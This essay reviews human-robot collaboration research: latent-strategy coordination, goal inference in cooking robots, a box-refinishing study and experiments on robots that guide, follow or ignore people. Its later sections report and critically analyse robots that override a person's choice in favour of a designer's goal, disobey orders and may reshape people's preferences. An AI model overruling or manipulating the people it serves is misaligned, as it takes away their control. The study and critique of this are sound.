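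The fixed-share rule comes with a mathematical guarantee that applies to strangers too. Each group's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the partner's actions. Suppose somebody could look back over a game of $T$ steps, divide it into $m$ stretches, and choose the best of $N$ groups for each stretch. With the best choice of share, the rule's total loss exceeds the loss of that ideal sequence by at most an amount of the order of

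$$\sqrt{T\left(m\ln N + m\ln\frac{T}{m}\right)}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per step shrinks as the game goes on. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents this as a guarantee that TALENTS does no worse with a completely new kind of partner than its best response to the closest strategy it has seen.

I would read it more narrowly. The algorithm's losses measure predictions, not points in the game, and the closest strategy may still be far from what the partner is doing. The TALENTS paper acknowledges that the method can only truly generalise to people who behave much like its training data.

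### Doing without a list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) takes a more radical approach, describing a cooking robot with no fixed list of dishes. A person makes a vague request, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts to cook. A large language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, and it adds and drops candidates as the person continues.

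The robot may also ask a question, but only when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of its belief, $-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, which is zero when it is sure of one dish and highest when all the candidates are equally likely. The penalty jumps after each question and then gradually falls. The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

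Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. When the robot asked no questions, its top guess of the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of an earlier system that relied on dialogue alone. But it made far fewer mistakes than that system, 4.9 per session against 13.4, perhaps because it chose actions that suited several dishes. Asking about two questions per session on average raised the accuracy of its top guess to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model.

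A correct list is still valuable, because when the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways of making each, and could ask questions, it made no mistakes and its top guess was right 95% of the time. The trials with a real robot involved only three people, all from the research group, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. The system also assumes that the person's goal stays the same throughout. Knowing the dish doesn't reveal the person's type, because two people making the same parfait may want quite different help. A robot that can ask about the dish could presumably also ask what help the person wants.

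A robot can also learn more about its partner without asking questions, by choosing actions that lead the person to reveal more. The MOMDP allows this in principle, since its observation function can depend on what the robot does. But the hand-set function of 2014 depended only on the person's preference, so none of the robot's actions could make the person's behavior more informative.

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer the work towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the cooking to the person, who must then put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. The robot then updates its belief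 with Bayes' rule, as before. Its planner scores each sequence of actions by how useful it would be for many dishes and how much it is likely to reveal about the person's goal.

In simulations with 30 recipes, sessions took an average of 0.7 steps more than necessary. A robot that chose actions mainly to gain information needed 7.0 extra steps, because it often committed to ingredients the dish didn't need. A robot that updated its belief without steering the person needed 11.0. The real-robot tests were only two case studies of the cooking task, with one of the researchers as the cook.

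This method goes back to a fixed list of goals and assumes that people never change their goal or make a mistake. It also doesn't allow either partner to wait. It should help a robot tell the listed goals apart sooner, but if a person's goal isn't on the list, the robot will probably settle on a wrong answer more quickly.

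## Acting on an inferred preference

In 2015, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their method on people who refinished a box while an industrial robot held it. They asked whether the robot moved the box as people wanted, and whether this saved time.

### The box experiment

Fifteen people provided the joint-action demonstrations, and another 36 took part in the experiment itself. Each worked from four positions set by the researchers: far-left, middle-left, middle-right and far-right. They were to refinish the left surface of the box from the two left positions and the right surface from the two right positions. The box began slightly tilted and off centre.

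Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants:

- The manual robot moved only when the participant told it to.
- The hand-coded robot planned with four types that an expert had picked out from the demonstrations. The expert also wrote a reward function for each type and kept changing it until the robot behaved satisfactorily.
- The learned robot planned with types and reward functions that the software had found. It also had four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it.

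The researchers excluded two participants who had left a page of their questionnaires blank. To keep the groups for the six possible orders equal in size, they also removed one person at random from each of the four groups that had lost nobody, leaving 30 people. Random removal shouldn't favour any of the robots, but it discarded four complete sets of answers.

Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about each robot. The table shows the p-values for two of the statements. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if people really rated the two robots alike.

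| Statement | Learned and hand-coded | Learned and manual | Hand-coded and manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot anticipated my actions" | 0.34 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| "The robot was responsive to me" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

People rated both planning robots as more anticipatory than the manual one. They rated the learned robot as more responsive than the hand-coded one, but not significantly more or less responsive than the manual one. The abstract gives the p-value for responsiveness as "p < 0.01", while the paper's table gives 0.01. Nikolaidis and colleagues don't report the average ratings, so the size of these differences is unknown.

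Nikolaidis and his colleagues suggest that the robot using the learned model seemed more responsive because the software had grouped people by their whole sequence of actions, while the expert had looked only at where they ended up. That is plausible, but the two robots also had different reward functions, which could equally explain the result.

The two planning robots otherwise received similar ratings for intelligence, accuracy, trustworthiness, anticipation and smoothness of movement. This similarity was confirmed with equivalence tests, which check whether two sets of ratings are close enough to count as the same. The result favors the method because, on these measures, the software matched an expert who tuned the rewards by hand.

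The evidence that the learned robot saved time is weaker:

| Robot | Average task time | Standard deviation | Average time the person stood idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 102.8 s | 8.3 s | 85.2 s |
| Hand-coded | 111.4 s | 8.9 s | 92.9 s |
| Manual | 107.4 s | 33.0 s | 89.8 s |

None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant. People were idle more than 80% of the time with every robot, so the times mostly measure how long it took to get the box into place. Their spread was about four times as large with the manual robot, because some people quickly found the right commands and others did not. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that predictable times make it easier to schedule work in a factory.

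They then ran an unplanned comparison of the learned and manual robots at each position. The learned robot was significantly faster at middle-left and far-right, and significantly slower at far-left, where a few simple commands were enough. They report no significant difference at middle-right. In the abstract, they mention only the gains and attribute them to trials where people found the robot hard to command. But they describe people struggling at middle-right and far-right, so this explanation doesn't account for the gain at middle-left.

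Some participants liked being able to stand still while the robot did the manoeuvring. One said that in the manual session she "had to think how to rotate the box". Several others preferred to be in control and complained that the planning robots made unnecessary movements.

### What the experiment could not show

The design has some limits that Nikolaidis and colleagues don't discuss. Both planning robots inferred the person's type, so the experiment never compared inference with using one policy for everyone. A single policy might have done badly here, since the robot had to present the left surface in some trials and the right in others. But a simple robot that only detected where the person was standing might have done well.

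A person's "type" depended partly on where they stood. The researchers decided where people stood and which surface they refinished, so a robot that inferred "left" had often inferred the researchers' instruction rather than a personal preference. One participant could count as several types in a single session without changing their mind. Tilting and lowering the box depended more on individual taste, although the best angle may also have varied with the person's position.

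The ratings for anticipation also don't show how much of the benefit came from learning about people. The manual robot did nothing until it received a command, so it could hardly have seemed to anticipate anyone. The comparison does show that people noticed the planning robots acting unprompted.

### When the robot may know better

Cross-training and the type-based method share a premise, which is that the robot's reward should be the same as the human's. In their 2017 summary of this work, Nikolaidis and colleagues call it a "leader-assistant" model and write it as

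$$R^R \equiv R^H$$

where $R^R$ is the robot's reward function and $R^H$ the human's. If a person prefers a poor way of doing the job, the robot will then help them do it that way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped this premise because a robot may have information that its partner lacks. Suppose the two are carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor points forward, so it should face the door, but a partner who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way. The robot now has its own reward function, $R^R \neq R^H$, which favours facing the door.

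The robot could insist on its own strategy, but the partner might stop trusting it. In mutual adaptation, the robot estimates how willing the person is to change strategy, and then either guides or follows them. The hidden variable now includes the person's "adaptability", $\alpha$, as well as their preference. Adaptability is the probability that they will switch to the robot's strategy after seeing it, rather than keep their own. The model assumes that people base this choice on only the last few steps, because people don't remember or analyse everything their partner has done.

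The robot starts by considering five values of $\alpha$ equally likely. If the robot and the person clearly want different things, Bayes' rule changes its belief as follows:

| What the person does | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
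| Switches at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At first, the robot expects the person to switch with probability 0.5. This falls to 0.25 after they insist once and to 0.17 after they insist twice, so the robot has less and less reason to hold out.

### Following, guiding and ignoring

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with a joystick-controlled robot arm, a device that could help people who have limited use of their own arms. Because the robot could ignore the joystick signals, the researchers added a penalty for disagreeing with the person. A robot carrying a table with someone has to take that person into account even if its only goal is to finish, since the table won't move if they push in opposite directions.

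The researchers recruited 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a robot. Each participant said which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first, and the researchers set the robot to treat the other one as better. This was meant to represent a case in which, say, one bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot got 11 points for the "better" bottle and 10 for the person's choice, and lost up to 0.32 points for each step on which it seemed to be pursuing a different goal from the person. Without the discount on later rewards, the robot would lose 0.96 points over three steps of full disagreement, just less than the extra point for the better bottle, and a fourth step would make the disagreement a net loss.

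Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot followed the person, inferring which bottle they wanted and helping them reach it. Another used mutual adaptation to guide the person. It often began by moving straight ahead, which didn't commit it to either bottle, and watched whether the person changed direction. The third ignored the person and always went to the better bottle.

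| | Following | Guiding | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| What happened | 15 people steered to their own choice every time | 9 people reached the robot's choice in the last round, and 12 did so at least once | The robot always reached its own choice |
| Team performance | Lowest | Significantly better than following | Significantly better than guiding |
| Trust | Not significantly different from guiding | 3.94 out of 5 | Significantly lower than guiding (p = 0.010) |

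Collaboration ratings followed the same pattern, averaging 3.91 for the guiding robot. Only one person who changed their choice while working with it gave a reason unrelated to the robot's actions. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can change what people do.

The claim that it does so without losing their trust is less certain. With 16 and 17 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust. The researchers had also warned people who worked with the following or guiding robot that it had "a mind of its own" and might not obey. They describe no such warning for people who worked with the ignoring robot, so surprise may partly explain those people's lower trust.

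A study of the table-carrying task provides better evidence on trust. In his doctoral thesis, Nikolaidis describes an online experiment that he and his colleagues ran with 69 people, who chose which way to turn the table and watched videos of it moving. Of those who worked with the guiding robot, 57% changed to its strategy, compared with 26% of those who did cross-training. A non-inferiority test found that trust in the guiding robot was at most half a point lower than in the cross-training group on the five-point scale.

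### Does the robot have good grounds?

In the bottle experiment, the "better" bottle was the one the participant had not chosen, so the performance score measured how often people gave up their choice. A robot that always did the opposite of what they asked got the maximum score. Nikolaidis and colleagues state that they assume the robot knows the best goal. A real robot would need a reason to believe that it does. It might know that a bottle is heavy but not that the person wants it moved first because it is leaking.

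Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a related case, in which a robot disobeys people's orders in order to serve their own preferences. The robot infers from past orders how much weight the person gives to each feature of an outcome, and then takes the action that seems best by those weights. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is

$$\Delta = E[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})]$$

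where $R$ is the person's own reward. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and it plans with its average estimate of the weights, $\Delta$ is never negative. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences, the robot can do better than they would by giving the orders themselves. It has more to gain from a more erratic person, but it also learns more slowly, because their orders are a poorer guide to what they want.

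The result depends on a correct model. When the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. Extra, irrelevant features are less harmful because they make the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, designers make robots err on the side of obedience.

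They also propose that if a robot would disobey the person's first order, its list of features is probably incomplete. A robot that chooses the weights under which the person's orders are most probable should nearly always obey the first order, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best one.

This analysis doesn't justify mutual adaptation as it stands. Milli and colleagues' robot tries to maximise the person's reward, while the guiding robot maximises a reward set by its designer. The two rewards may lead to the same action if the person would agree with the guiding robot on learning that a bottle is too heavy, but not if the person has a reason for their preference that the designer never thought of.

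The best defense of the guiding robot is that it yields to people who don't adapt, so anyone who really minds can get their way by insisting. This limits the harm, but whether the robot yields depends heavily on the penalty for disagreement. In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that the robot ignored the person completely with any penalty below 0.32 and nearly always did what the person wanted with a penalty of 0.45 or more. The experiment used 0.32, at the bottom of the range in which the robot yields at all.

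Even at that setting, some simulated people who never adapted ended up with the robot's choice. They had moved straight ahead at first, and the robot was already close to its own goal when it inferred that they were stubborn.

Yielding to stubborn people is also an unreliable way to protect good choices, because adaptability measures whether a person gives way, which has little to do with whether they are right. Someone with a good reason for their choice may give way out of politeness or because they assume the robot knows something they don't, while someone who is mistaken may hold out. A person's adaptability can also change between tasks. Only half of the people who adapted to the robot while carrying the table did so when they later passed it in a hallway.

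A robot could instead explain itself. In another online study, with 151 people, everyone whose robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" adopted its strategy, compared with 60% of those whose robot couldn't speak. A robot that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" persuaded 79%, not significantly more than the silent robot. Some participants resented it, including one who wrote, "He thinks that he knows better than me."

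The robot gave no reason for either its instruction or its claim to know best. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that it could have explained that it couldn't see the door, but they did not test this. People complied more readily with the instruction than with the claim, so their compliance is poor evidence that the robot had convinced them.

The robot may also change what people want, not just what they do. In one model in the 2017 summary, people may adopt the robot's reward function after seeing the results of its actions. If someone prefers the left bottle beforehand and the right one afterwards, it's unclear which preference the robot should have served. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding what an AI system should aim for when preferences change. All of them either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system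 too cautious.

### Preference, performance and control

People may want the robot to do something other than what gets the task done well, and the box experiment suggests that how much control they want is separate from both. People who were quicker with the manual robot tended to like manual control more, with a moderately strong correlation of −0.58 between task time and this preference. The correlation doesn't show whether they liked control because they were good at it.

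Other studies also find that people don't always prefer the fastest option. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with one that brought bricks and pointed out mistakes unasked. The task took longer with the robot's help, yet 67% of participants liked the unprompted help best.

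*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people tended to choose modes that took more effort but gave them more control. It also describes an experiment in which people's preference for how forcefully the robot helped seemed to depend on how well it predicted their intentions and how complex they found the task. This fits the box experiment, where the robot's initiative was most useful when people didn't know which commands to give.

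People may value control even when it makes no difference to the result. In an experiment with 116 people, *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) compared computer partners in a game while holding their performance constant. Participants strongly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could set over one whose settings were hidden. They also judged the partner they could control to be more predictable, effective and enjoyable.

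The guiding robot in the bottle experiment uses a single number, the penalty for disagreement, to represent every reason not to overrule someone. Suppose three people all keep pushing the joystick to the left. One wants the left bottle for a good reason, another doesn't care which bottle comes first but wants to make the decision, and the third hasn't noticed that the left bottle is too heavy for the arm. The robot will infer that all three have low adaptability and give way to them. That is right for the first person, but it would be better to let the second choose from the start, and the third needs to be told about the weight.

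*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that assigns and schedules tasks according to both a person's performance and whether they prefer to lead or follow. The robot can then distinguish a slow worker who likes to lead from one who would welcome instructions.
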